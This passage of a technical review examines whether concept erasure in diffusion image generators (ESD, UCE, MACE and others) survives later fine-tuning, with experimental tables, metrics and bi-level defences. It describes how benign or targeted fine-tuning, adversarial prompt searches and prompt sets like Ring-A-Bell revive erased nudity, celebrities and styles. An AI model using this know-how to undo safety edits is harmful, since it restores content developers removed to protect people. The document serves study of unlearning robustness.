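# Robustness of machine unlearning to fine-tuning, and defences that simulate the attack in advance

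## How content is removed from a generative model, and how fine-tuning changes the model afterwards

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain content, without training a new model from scratch. The idea started with single training examples, as when a person invokes the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law and a company has to remove that person's records from its models as well as its databases. Work on image generators mostly aims to erase a whole category of content, such as nudity, a celebrity's face or a painter's style. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this broader aim, which researchers call concept erasure, from the older one. Concept erasure is harder to specify, because nobody can list the training pictures from which a model learned a style.

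After a developer removes content from an image generator, other people usually fine-tune the model, meaning that they train it further on a small collection of their own images. This often brings the erased content back, sometimes when the new images are harmless. Several groups have developed defences that simulate this fine-tuning during unlearning. Both the failure and the defences depend on how an image generator is built.

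### How a diffusion model learns

A text-to-image diffusion model produces a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time, guided by a written prompt. To train one, developers take a picture $x$ with its caption $c$, mix in random noise $\epsilon$ at a randomly chosen strength $t$, and have a neural network guess the noise from the spoiled picture and the caption. In the notation of Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, the spoiled picture and the training loss are

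$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}}(\theta;\mathcal{D})=\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim\mathcal{D},\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\|_2^2\,\right].$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset and $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)$ for the network's noise prediction. As $t$ grows, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so $x_t$ is almost entirely noise when $t$ is large. The loss is the average squared error of the prediction. A low loss on pictures of some subject means, roughly, that the model can generate that subject, so the same formula later serves as a measure of how much removed content a model has recovered.

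Stable Diffusion, the openly released model used in most of the experiments, applies this procedure to a compressed version of the picture. Its noise-predicting network is a U-Net, and the prompt enters through cross-attention layers, which match words to regions of the image. At each step of generation, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt $\emptyset$, and the sampler amplifies the difference between the two predictions. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, pushes the picture towards the prompt. The best-known erasure method uses it in reverse, to push the picture away from the content being removed.

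### Forgetting some things and keeping the rest

The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blocked unsafe images, but users with the code could switch it off. Its successor, version 2.0, was trained on filtered data, which took about 150,000 GPU-hours. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on 4,703 test prompts, version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts and version 2.0 still produced 417. Editing the weights of a trained model seemed to need less compute than retraining and to be harder to undo than a filter.

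Most such edits fit one template. The developer splits the data into a forget set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{forget}}$ and a retain set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{forget}})+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}).$$

The first term falls as the content disappears, the second rises if everything else gets worse, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The two terms can conflict. In *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models*, Wu, Le and colleagues used a weighted sum of this kind to erase the class "airplane" from a small image model. Updates that agreed with the preservation goal tended to oppose the erasing goal, and vice versa.

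### ESD: retraining towards a target that avoids the concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method from the 2023 paper by Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, needs only the name of the concept. Its starting point is a formula for the distribution of images that the edited model should produce:

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

The more strongly an image $x$ shows the concept $c$, the less likely it becomes, with $\eta$ controlling the strength of the penalty. The weights $\theta^*$ belong to the original model, which stays frozen throughout. Bayes' rule turns the denominator into a difference between predictions with and without the concept. Write $g_\emptyset$ for the frozen model's noise guess with an empty prompt and $g_c$ for its guess with the concept as the prompt. The target for the edited model's guess is then

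$$\tilde\epsilon=g_\emptyset-\eta\,(g_c-g_\emptyset).$$

If the frozen model predicts 0.2 at one point in the image with an empty prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "nudity", then with $\eta=1$ the target is $0.2-(0.5-0.2)=-0.1$. This is as far below the empty-prompt prediction as the "nudity" prediction is above it. ESD trains a second copy of the model until its prediction for "nudity" matches such targets, which took 1,000 small updates in the original experiments. ESD needs no training pictures because the model generates its own partly denoised examples.

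The choice of weights matters a good deal. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so the concept fades mainly when the prompt names it, and this suits artists' styles. ESD-u changes all the other layers of the U-Net and suppresses the concept even when the prompt never mentions it. For nudity, where many offending prompts look innocent, Gandikota and colleagues preferred ESD-u, which cut the count of 796 to 134. Increasing $\eta$ removed more and damaged more:

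| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Drop in classifier accuracy on images of ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Some concepts were harder to erase. After "church" was erased, a classifier still recognised churches in 54% of the images, down from 74%, and sometimes the erasure removed little more than the crosses.

The 2023 paper described the removal as permanent, adding that "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Later work on fine-tuning has refuted this claim, but researchers still use the method. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) uses an adapted ESD loss as a baseline for flow-matching generators, which predict a velocity instead of noise, and *Obliviate* (2026) applies negative guidance to models that build an image piece by piece. In those models too, a larger $\eta$ generally erases more and lowers image quality.

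### UCE: rewriting the link between words and pictures

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, did away with training altogether. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) works on two matrices in each cross-attention layer, which turn the numerical code of a word, its embedding, into a "key" and a "value". The key determines which parts of the picture the word influences, and the value carries what it contributes there. UCE replaces each original matrix $W^*$ with a new $W$ that treats an unwanted word as if it were some other word. Let $c_i$ be the embeddings to erase, $a_i$ their substitutes and $c_j$ the embeddings to keep. The new matrix minimises

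$$\sum_{i}\|Wc_i-W^*a_i\|_2^2+\sum_{j}\|Wc_j-W^*c_j\|_2^2 .$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and its solution takes one line:

$$W=W^*\Big(\sum_i a_ic_i^\top+\sum_j c_jc_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_ic_i^\top+\sum_j c_jc_j^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

The editor erases the painter Kelly McKernan by mapping her name to "art", and suppresses nudity by mapping the word "nudity" to the empty prompt. The edit takes less than a minute. Later versions, including the one in *Empty SPACE* (2026), add a third term to guarantee that the last matrix in the formula has an inverse.

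UCE has both the forget and retain terms of the general template, and the retain term helps preserve the model's other outputs. With 100 artists erased at once, Stable Diffusion's scores for image quality and agreement with the prompt stayed close to the original, but they collapsed with 500. UCE leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so whatever the other layers encode about a painter's brushwork is still there, though no longer linked to the painter's name.

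An edit's success can depend on how it is implemented. In the original paper, UCE reduced a classifier's recognition of golf balls from 97.4% to 0.8%. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, applied UCE to golf balls in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that recognition was still 80% after the edit, before any fine-tuning. They suspect that the settings and the format of the text embeddings caused the difference. Experiments on revival therefore need a measurement immediately after unlearning, to distinguish content that returned from content that was never removed.

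Other methods appear in later experiments, most of them variations on these two:

- SDD trains the model's guess for a concept to match its own guess for an empty prompt.
- RECE repeats UCE, each time searching for new embeddings that still evoke the concept and erasing those as well.
- MACE combines a closed-form edit with small trained adapters, for up to 100 concepts.
- SalUn and SHS first locate the weights that matter most for a concept and then retrain only those.
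- EraseDiff alternates between erasing and preserving, to avoid the conflict that Wu and colleagues observed.
- Receler inserts small eraser modules and trains them against hostile prompts.
- AdvUnlearn adds hostile prompts to ESD's training, and its usual release changes the text encoder.
- SafeGen retrains self-attention layers so that sexual images come out as a blurred mosaic.
- LCFDSD pushes the internal representations of clean and harmful images apart, to make harmful fine-tuning more difficult.

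Immunisation is a related family of methods that change a model before release so that it resists learning a designated harmful skill but remains adaptable to other tasks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) test four of these methods in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*. IMMA shifts the weights so that a simulated fine-tuning run ends with a high loss, and MIMA extends immunisation to several concepts at once. CLAMP alters the training dynamics so that even long runs make little progress, and CONDNUM makes a harmful classification task numerically difficult to learn.

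### What happens when someone trains the model further

Fine-tuning usually continues with the original loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}}$ on a new dataset $\mathcal{D}_{\text{FT}}$. In its simplest form each step is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\tau\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DM}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{FT}}),$$

where $\tau$ is the step size. The forget set appears nowhere in this rule. Unless the user adds something, nothing in the procedure rewards the model for keeping old content out.

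Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, for each chosen weight matrix $W$, which is then replaced by $W+BA$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while a rank-4 LoRA adjusts 8,000. LoRA has become a standard tool because it trains so few numbers. Personalisation methods teach a model something narrower, such as one dog or one face. DreamBooth, for instance, ties a handful of photographs of a dog to a special identifier, so that a prompt containing the identifier produces images of that dog.

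The fine-tuning data matter as much as the method, and there are three main cases. In benign fine-tuning, the data contain none of the removed content and the user does not want to restore it. Contaminated data are mostly harmless but include some of the removed content, by accident or design. Malicious fine-tuning is meant to restore the content, usually by training on examples of it. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the defence ResAlign, covers the whole range by swapping sexual images into otherwise clean datasets in proportions from 0 to 100%.

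Papers use these terms loosely. Gao and colleagues at one point describe a model as "maliciously finetuned" even though the data are unrelated and benign. The meaning of "unrelated" also varies. After erasing 100 celebrities, Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities, which are benign but still close to what was erased. Aladawi and colleagues arranged their fine-tuning data in ten stages of increasing distance from the erased concept.

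It also matters who runs the training. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, and the publisher can't control what they do with them. In the threat model of Li and colleagues, the attacker chooses the data and the training method and may also alter the released weights before training begins. A provider that offers fine-tuning through its own interface keeps the weights and can screen the uploaded data, restrict the settings, or test the result before anyone uses it. With these controls, unlearning that fails under unrestricted training might still be useful. Most of the defences for image models can't rely on them.

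### Optimising for what comes after

A developer who expects a model to be fine-tuned can try to choose weights that will still be safe afterwards. This leads to bi-level optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another. The inner problem simulates fine-tuning, starting from the weights $\theta$ and ending at $\theta^{\text{FT}}$. The outer problem adjusts $\theta$ according to how the model behaves at $\theta^{\text{FT}}$.

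A model with a single weight is enough to see the effect. Say the erased content stays away when the weight is near 0, so that the harm is $\theta^2$, while the user's data pull the weight towards 10 through the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-10)^2$. One step of size 0.1 gives

$$\theta^{\text{FT}}=\theta-0.1(\theta-10)=0.9\,\theta+1.$$

Ordinary unlearning sets $\theta=0$, so harm is 0 at release and 1 after fine-tuning. A developer who instead minimises the sum of the two harms, $\theta^2+(0.9\,\theta+1)^2$, sets $\theta$ to about $-0.50$, which raises harm at release to 0.25 but lowers harm after fine-tuning to 0.31.

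To find that value by gradient descent, the developer needs the hypergradient, which is the slope of the final harm with respect to the *starting* weight. At $\theta=0$ the final weight is 1, where the slope of the harm with respect to the final weight is 2. Moving the starting weight by one unit moves the final weight by only 0.9, so the hypergradient is 1.8. In a real model the factor 0.9 becomes an enormous matrix for every training step, and much of the work on these defences goes into approximating it.

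In the example, the prepared model loses most of its advantage if the user takes a step of 0.5 instead of 0.1. Harm after fine-tuning is then about 22.6 for the prepared model and 25 for the unprepared one. The simulated attacker is the data, method and settings that the developer rehearses, and real users may choose different ones. EraseDiff is also bi-level, but its inner problem is erasure and its outer problem is preservation, so it does not simulate fine-tuning.

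### Measuring removal and damage

For sexual content, researchers generate images from a fixed list of prompts and report the share that an automatic detector flags. Gao and colleagues call their version the nudity score, and the ResAlign paper reports an inappropriate rate. Both use prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts shared online that turned out to produce unsafe images. The figures are meaningfully comparable only within one paper. Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a nudity score of 97% in Gao and colleagues' tests and an inappropriate rate of 36% in the ResAlign paper, while the 796 flagged images in the ESD paper are 17% of its prompts. The three teams used different selections from I2P, which probably explains most of the gap.

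Detectors also make mistakes. The ESD team checked their detector, NudeNet, by hand and found that it gave too many false positives for male genitalia. Testing on a fixed list of prompts also reveals little about how a model responds to other prompts. In Gao and colleagues' tests, a model had a nudity score of only 4.93% after unlearning with RECE, but an attack that searches for hostile prompts succeeded against it 65% of the time.

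For objects, characters and celebrities, the usual measure is classifier accuracy, the share of generated images in which a separate recognition model finds the erased subject. This measure is unreliable for subjects the classifier recognises poorly. The classifier in the ESD study recognised only 15.6% of the cassette players drawn by the *unedited* model, so a low score after erasure is weak evidence that the model has lost the concept. Any cut-off for counting a subject as revived is also somewhat arbitrary. Aladawi and colleagues require both a classifier accuracy of at least 30% and a text-to-image similarity within 0.02 of the original model's.

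Two other metrics measure collateral damage. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Wu and colleagues point out that a good FID can hide a lack of variety, and they report fidelity and diversity separately. FID can also improve when content is removed. ESD-u scored 13.68, compared with 14.50 for the original model, perhaps because the reference photographs contain no nudity. The CLIP score uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to measure how well an image fits its caption, and higher is better. It does not detect changes that leave the caption true. After UCE erased 50 artists, the CLIP score barely changed, although the same prompt and random seed produced visibly different pictures.

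A broken model can do as well on every removal score as a model that has lost only one concept, since an image of pure static contains no nudity. Suriyakumar and colleagues had this problem with SDD, which damaged the model so badly on the unsafe-content task that they left the result out.

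## Experiments on fine-tuning unlearned image models

To test whether an erasure lasts, researchers erase a concept from a model, fine-tune the model on images that don't contain it, and then prompt the model for it again. Suriyakumar and colleagues ran this test on seven erasure methods, none of which has a specific defence against later training. At least some of the erased content came back in most runs. The amount depended heavily on the method, and almost nothing returned with UCE.

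### How much comes back

The largest task was to erase 100 celebrities at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities, including George Takei and Kate Upton, and counted how often a face recogniser found the erased people when a prompt named them. In the object task they erased automobiles, ships and birds and fine-tuned on pictures of things such as trout, roses and lobsters. In the copyright task they erased Iron Man and fine-tuned on nine other characters, including Gandalf and SpongeBob. The unsafe-content task covered hate, self-harm, violence and harassment, and its fine-tuning data came from I2P prompts that had produced no flagged image in ten attempts. Fine-tuning lasted 1,000 steps. Most runs used LoRA, but for UCE the researchers trained all the weights.

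The table gives the percentage of test images in which an automatic judge found the erased content, first after unlearning and then after fine-tuning.

| Method | 100 celebrities | Three objects | Unsafe content | Iron Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 | 0 → 10.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 35.5 | no usable model | 0 → 10.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 | 0 → 36.7 |
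| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 | 0 → 13.3 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 | 0 → 10.0 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 | 10.0 → 26.7 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 | 0 → 0 |

EraseDiff on objects is probably the most striking case, because the erasure looked perfect until fine-tuning completely reversed it. MACE resisted fine-tuning much better, and its score on objects even fell slightly. Iron Man returned less often than the celebrities, but those scores rest on five prompts and a few random seeds, so differences of a few points mean little.

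Switching to a newer base model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, didn't prevent revival. The researchers tested only ESD, SDD and UCE on it. After fine-tuning, ESD went from 29.1% to 92.9% on celebrities and from 15.5% to 78.0% on unsafe content, while UCE stayed below 0.5% on celebrities. Revival also doesn't require 1,000 steps of training, since 20 steps on 250 pictures brought back some of the ten celebrities that MACE had erased.

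Suriyakumar and colleagues tested whether revival gets worse as a developer erases more concepts, which might be expected because all the erasures share the same weights. They varied the number of erased celebrities up to 100 and the number of erased objects from one to five. Revival rose sharply with the number of erased concepts for ESD but showed no such trend for the other six methods. They could not run the same comparison on fictional characters, because erasing more than one badly damaged the characters that were supposed to stay.

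They also found that, after fine-tuning, a model would sometimes draw an erased object when the prompt asked for a different one, such as an automobile when asked for an airplane. A user could therefore see erased content without asking for it. This was rare. Across 2,000 prompts, the highest rate was 0.77%, for SDD with five objects erased, and the standard deviation was larger than the rate. Models unlearned with SalUn, SHS or EraseDiff never did this. The count includes only images where the unlearned model had not shown the erased object before fine-tuning, but it is not compared with a count for the unedited model, which may also occasionally draw a car next to an airplane.

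### Near and distant training data

Pictures of other celebrities are still close to the erased material. George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, tested fine-tuning on data progressively less related to it. For each erased concept, they had a language model list ten related concepts, then ranked these by how similar their text embeddings were to the erased concept's. The list for "golf ball" runs from golf clubs and golf tees, through tennis balls and soccer balls, to yoga mats and piano keyboards. They generated 50 pictures per concept with Stable Diffusion 3 and trained the unlearned model on each concept in turn, closest first, for eight epochs (passes through the pictures). To keep golf balls out of the golf-tee pictures, they prompted the generator to avoid them and screened the results with a classifier.

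The table shows how often, in percent, a classifier recognised the erased concept before fine-tuning and after all ten stages. A dash marks a combination missing from *The Illusion of Unlearning*.

| Erased concept | Unedited model | ESD | MACE | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 98 | 0 → 54 | 0 → 15 | 1 → 11 |
| Dog | 100 | 18 → 100 | 28 → 49 | 0 → 5 |
| Pikachu | 100 | 0 → 39 | 3 → 24 | 0 → 2 |
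| Brad Pitt | 68 | 3 → 54 | 4 → 33 | 4 → 24 |
| Van Gogh's style | 98 | 8 → 44 | – | 31 → 53 |
| Nudity | 95 | 24 → 73 | 16 → 70 | – |

The golf-ball and Van Gogh tests used 100 images each, so those percentages could be off by roughly ten points in either direction. The methods still rank in much the same order as in the experiments of Suriyakumar and colleagues, with erased concepts returning most after ESD and least after UCE.

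Most of the recovery came in the early stages of fine-tuning. After ESD had erased golf balls, recognition reached 34% with training on four golfing concepts and 53% with three kinds of sports equipment, then rose only one percentage point with frisbees, yoga mats and piano keyboards. This is consistent with the idea that similar data do more to revive a concept. But the later stages also came after more training, and early training might restore most of what can be restored regardless of what the images show. Running the stages in reverse order would separate the two explanations.

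George and colleagues count a concept as revived only if both the classifier result and the CLIP score reach their cut-offs, a rule that Aladawi and colleagues later used. By this rule, MACE and Receler resisted the revival of nudity because their CLIP scores stayed low, even though the classifier found nudity in 70% and 61% of their images, respectively, after fine-tuning. A developer worried about unsafe images would be unlikely to agree that MACE had resisted revival.

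Of these experiments, *SPQR*, a benchmark by Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), uses the fine-tuning data least related to the erased content. It concerns users who have no interest in that content. They applied eleven unlearning methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fine-tuned the resulting models on about 5,000 captioned everyday photographs. Separate runs used similar photographs with captions in Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi, cartoons and other artworks, or medical scans. Two automatic detectors then checked the models' output for harmful images. On 250 images labelled by three people, the detectors missed about 11% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless ones.

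Their robustness score is supposed to depend on $\Delta_h$, the rise in harmfulness after fine-tuning:

$$R=\frac{1}{1+\exp(\Delta_h)}.$$

If fine-tuning changes nothing, $\Delta_h=0$ and $R=0.5$. The published scores go up to 1.0, which the formula can't produce. SalUn, for example, left a harmfulness of only 0.2 on a scale of 100. Even if fine-tuning removed all of that, $R$ would be at most 0.55, but SalUn scores 1.000 in one setting. It seems safest to use the scores to rank methods, with higher meaning more stable, and not to convert them back into rates of harmful images.

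By this ranking, the choice of fine-tuning data matters a lot. STEREO, an erasure method that trains against hostile prompts, scored 0.38 after fine-tuning on everyday photographs and 0.96 after medical scans. The photographs contain many people, unlike the scans, which again suggests that similarity to the erased content matters. Most methods also scored lower with foreign captions than with English ones, even when the pictures were of the same kind. ESD fell from 0.68 to an average of 0.29 across the four languages, and UCE from 0.94 to 0.57.

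The user would probably not notice any of this, because image quality improved after fine-tuning for all eleven methods, and agreement with the prompt stayed the same or improved. Alam and colleagues reversed some of the damage by applying the erasure a second time, after which RECE regained 86% of its original safety level, ESD 81% and Forget-Me-Not 60%.

Revival also occurs in newer image models. Alam and colleagues found much the same gap between ESD and UCE on Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which is built on a transformer instead of a U-Net. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) also showed that erased concepts can return on FLUX.

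### Which weights the user trains

Alam and colleagues compared three ways of fine-tuning on the everyday photographs. Their robustness scores for eight of the methods were:

| Method | All weights | Cross-attention only | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| UCE | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| SalUn | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| ESD | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| MACE | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SHS | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
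| STEREO | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

They conclude that LoRA does less damage to most erasures, and suggest that this is because its small added matrices have too little capacity to disturb what the erasure changed. A further test supports this explanation. Doubling the LoRA's rank from 8 to 16, which doubles the number of trainable values, made every method they tried less robust.

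But the LoRA runs lasted only one to three epochs, while the runs on all the weights lasted ten to twenty, so LoRA may seem less harmful partly because it involved less training. LoRA can still do harm. Suriyakumar and colleagues used it for most of their runs, including those in which the figure for celebrities erased with ESD rose from 14.4% to 95.0%.

The choice of which weights to edit during erasure also matters. Suriyakumar and colleagues erased a single celebrity and Iron Man with three versions of ESD, which edited the cross-attention layers, all the other layers, or the whole network. Editing the cross-attention layers limited revival more than editing the other layers did, and editing the whole network was only slightly better. Both concepts can be prompted by name, so the result may not apply to nudity.

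### Why UCE often holds

UCE is the simplest method in these experiments, and it is usually among the most durable in the benign tests. RECE, which repeats UCE's edit, does better still in the SPQR benchmark. One possible explanation is that the edit itself is harder to undo. Another is that later training does not change the edited weights.

Suriyakumar and colleagues found that a LoRA run did not revive the celebrities UCE had erased. To test whether LoRA had merely missed the matrices UCE edits, they then trained every weight in the model and, separately, only the cross-attention layers, where UCE makes its changes. With 100 celebrities erased, recognition went from 0.1% to 0.3% when they trained every weight and stayed at 0.1% when they trained only cross-attention. Neither run restored the names, although both could change the edited matrices, which counts against that explanation.

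There is a sense, however, in which training can change a matrix and still miss the edit. UCE's matrices act on the embeddings of words. If the fine-tuning captions contain embeddings $c_i$, one gradient step changes such a matrix $W$ by

$$\Delta W=-\tau\sum_i g_i c_i^\top,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \Delta W\,c=-\tau\sum_i g_i\,(c_i^\top c),$$

where $g_i$ is the error signal that arrives at the matrix's output and $c$ is the embedding of an erased name. The last factor, $c_i^\top c$, measures how far the two embeddings point in the same direction. If it is near zero for every word in the captions, the matrix treats the erased name as it did before, however much its individual entries have moved. Captions about George Takei might therefore do little to the entry for Jennifer Aniston. This would also fit the weaker results with foreign captions, which may push the matrices in directions that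 English captions rarely use, though nobody has tested that explanation.

Editing cross-attention layers can't fully explain UCE's robustness, because ESD can edit them too and the celebrities it had erased came back after fine-tuning. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that the directness of UCE's edit also matters, since it maps a celebrity's name straight to something general such as "a person". MACE instead changes how the model treats the surrounding words in a prompt and then adds trained adapters, which may be easier to undo. ESD might have a similar weakness if part of its suppression depends on words that all celebrity prompts share. The fine-tuning captions and the test prompts both included the phrase "A portrait of", so training on one person could weaken the suppression of another if that suppression depended on the phrase.

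UCE's good results depend on which prompts are used to test it. Its score of 0.94 in the SPQR benchmark comes from one collection of harmful prompts. On Ring-A-Bell, a collection written to get around safety measures, the same fine-tuned model scored 0.38, while RECE scored 0.73.

### Erasures that had already failed

A method can look stable because it removed very little. The prompts in the unsafe-content task had previously produced unsafe images at least 70% of the time. The figure was 64.9% after UCE and 67.0% after fine-tuning. This small rise is almost no evidence about durability, since most of the content was never removed. SalUn on objects is similar, at 83.1% after unlearning, but the standard deviation across three random seeds was 53 points, so it evidently worked in some runs and did nothing in others.

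George and colleagues found the same problem with styles. UCE left Van Gogh's style recognisable in 31% of images, Picasso's in 51% and a cartoon style in 50%, so by their rule these styles counted as revived before any fine-tuning. Concept Ablation, a method that retrains the model to replace a concept with a broader one, left Van Gogh's style recognisable in 96% of images, compared with 98% for the unedited model.

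UCE's initial erasure of golf balls varies widely between laboratories. It was almost complete in the original UCE paper but not in the tests of Aladawi and colleagues. In later work, George and colleagues reduced recognition to about 1%, while Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, reduced it only to 68.5%. The substitute concept may partly explain the difference, as George and colleagues mapped "golf ball" to "outdoor activity" and another choice could make the erasure less complete. Whatever the cause, any claim that UCE resists revival applies only to the particular edits tested.

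### Whether the content was hidden or removed

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper et al., 2025) distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs. The return of erased content after fine-tuning suggests that these methods only suppress it, leaving it in the model, though the strength of this evidence depends on what the new training data contained.

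Liu and Zhang set out to test this directly, using data that a benign user would not have. They erased ten kinds of object and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with ESD and with UCE, and then trained the models to produce the erased concept again. One set of runs used DreamBooth with pictures of the concept. The other used a reversed form of ESD's own training signal. Averaged over the ten objects, a classifier's accuracy was:

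| Erasure method | Unedited model | After erasure | After DreamBooth | After reversed ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

UCE was durable against benign training but did not withstand training aimed at the erased object. For cassette players, Liu and Zhang found that this targeted training took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. Cassette players are a poor example, though, because even the unedited model rarely draws a recognisable one.

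Liu and Zhang take the results to mean that the erasures suppress concepts without eliminating them. The DreamBooth runs do not establish this, because DreamBooth is designed to teach a model things it has never seen. A model with no trace of chain saws left could still learn to draw them from pictures. After UCE and DreamBooth, the model drew recognisable chain saws 98.5% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the unedited model, so the new pictures must have taught it something. The scores for painters' styles raise another doubt. After ESD and DreamBooth, the CLIP score for Caravaggio was 0.971, compared with 0.226 for the unedited model. Pictures that match their captions well usually score around 0.3, so the high figure may reflect something other than a recovered style.

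The reversed-ESD runs are more suggestive. In models erased with ESD, they brought most objects back to within a few points of their original scores, including cassette players, which the restored model drew about as badly as the unedited one. That looks more like recovering old knowledge than learning afresh. If the erased model supplied the training signal, the knowledge must have survived the erasure, but if the signal came from the unedited model, the run could have copied the knowledge back in. Liu and Zhang describe the signal as internal to the erased model, though their notation doesn't quite rule out the unedited model as the source.

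Benign fine-tuning gives better evidence, because the data exclude the erased content. Pictures of ten other celebrities can't teach a model what Jennifer Aniston looks like, so if her face returns after 20 or even 1,000 steps, the information was almost certainly still in the weights. The inference is weaker for broad categories. A model might learn enough from pictures of tennis balls and golf tees to generate a passable golf ball, or enough from Impressionist and Fauvist pictures for a classifier to label its output as Van Gogh. Many of the test prompts for his style also specified swirling skies or sunflowers, which would make that label more likely.

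A control model, never trained on the concept but given exactly the same fine-tuning, would settle the matter. None of these studies of image generators has one, and training one from scratch would be very expensive. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) could include such a control because it used small image classifiers. It tried to make them forget a set of unusual training pictures, such as atypical airplanes, and then fine-tuned them on the retain set alone. With many of the unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. A classifier that had never trained on those pictures stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the difference can only come from something the unlearning left behind.

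That result is strong, but it concerns individual pictures and small classifiers. For typical pictures the contrast disappears, since a classifier gets an ordinary airplane right whether or not it has trained on that particular one. Similarly, the rest of a generator's knowledge may sometimes be enough to rebuild an erased concept. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) traced much of the apparent forgetting in unlearned models to a mismatch between the network's internal features and its final classifying layer. UCE's edit to the link between words and pictures is a rough counterpart in image generators, although it is much harder to undo by accident.

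Some revivals may occur because fine-tuning repairs a model that unlearning had damaged. In the SPQR benchmark, EraseDiff left the model producing very poor images of any kind, and fine-tuning then improved its FID by 217 points, by far the largest gain of the eleven methods. The damaged model scored well on removal, as any broken model would, but the harmful images came back with everything else when fine-tuning repaired it. The knowledge was still there in this case too, hidden by the damage to the whole model.

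A concept's failure to return after fine-tuning is much weaker evidence that it was removed than its return is that it remained. Objects erased with UCE mostly did not return after benign fine-tuning but did when Liu and Zhang deliberately trained on them, so a developer who had run only the benign test might have concluded that they were gone. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the erasure. For someone with a legal right to have their data deleted, the erasure has failed if the information remains in the weights, even if it never appears in an image. A company that wants to keep nudity out of a children's drawing app cares about what the app draws, so an edit that survives the company's planned fine-tuning may be good enough.

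## Theoretical explanations of why removed content returns

Fine-tuning doesn't reward a model for keeping erased content out, but this alone doesn't explain why that content returns. For example, training on trout and roses could leave the model's forgetting of automobiles intact. Most explanations start from how the forget loss changes when fine-tuning moves the weights a little, but they differ over which part of that change matters.

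### When a training step undoes the erasure

Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ be the forget loss from the general template, which is low when the content is gone. Call its gradient $u$ and its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, $H$. If $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, one step of size $\tau$ moves the weights by $-\tau g$, and a Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta-\tau g)\approx\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)-\tau\,g^\top u+\tfrac{\tau^2}{2}\,g^\top Hg .$$

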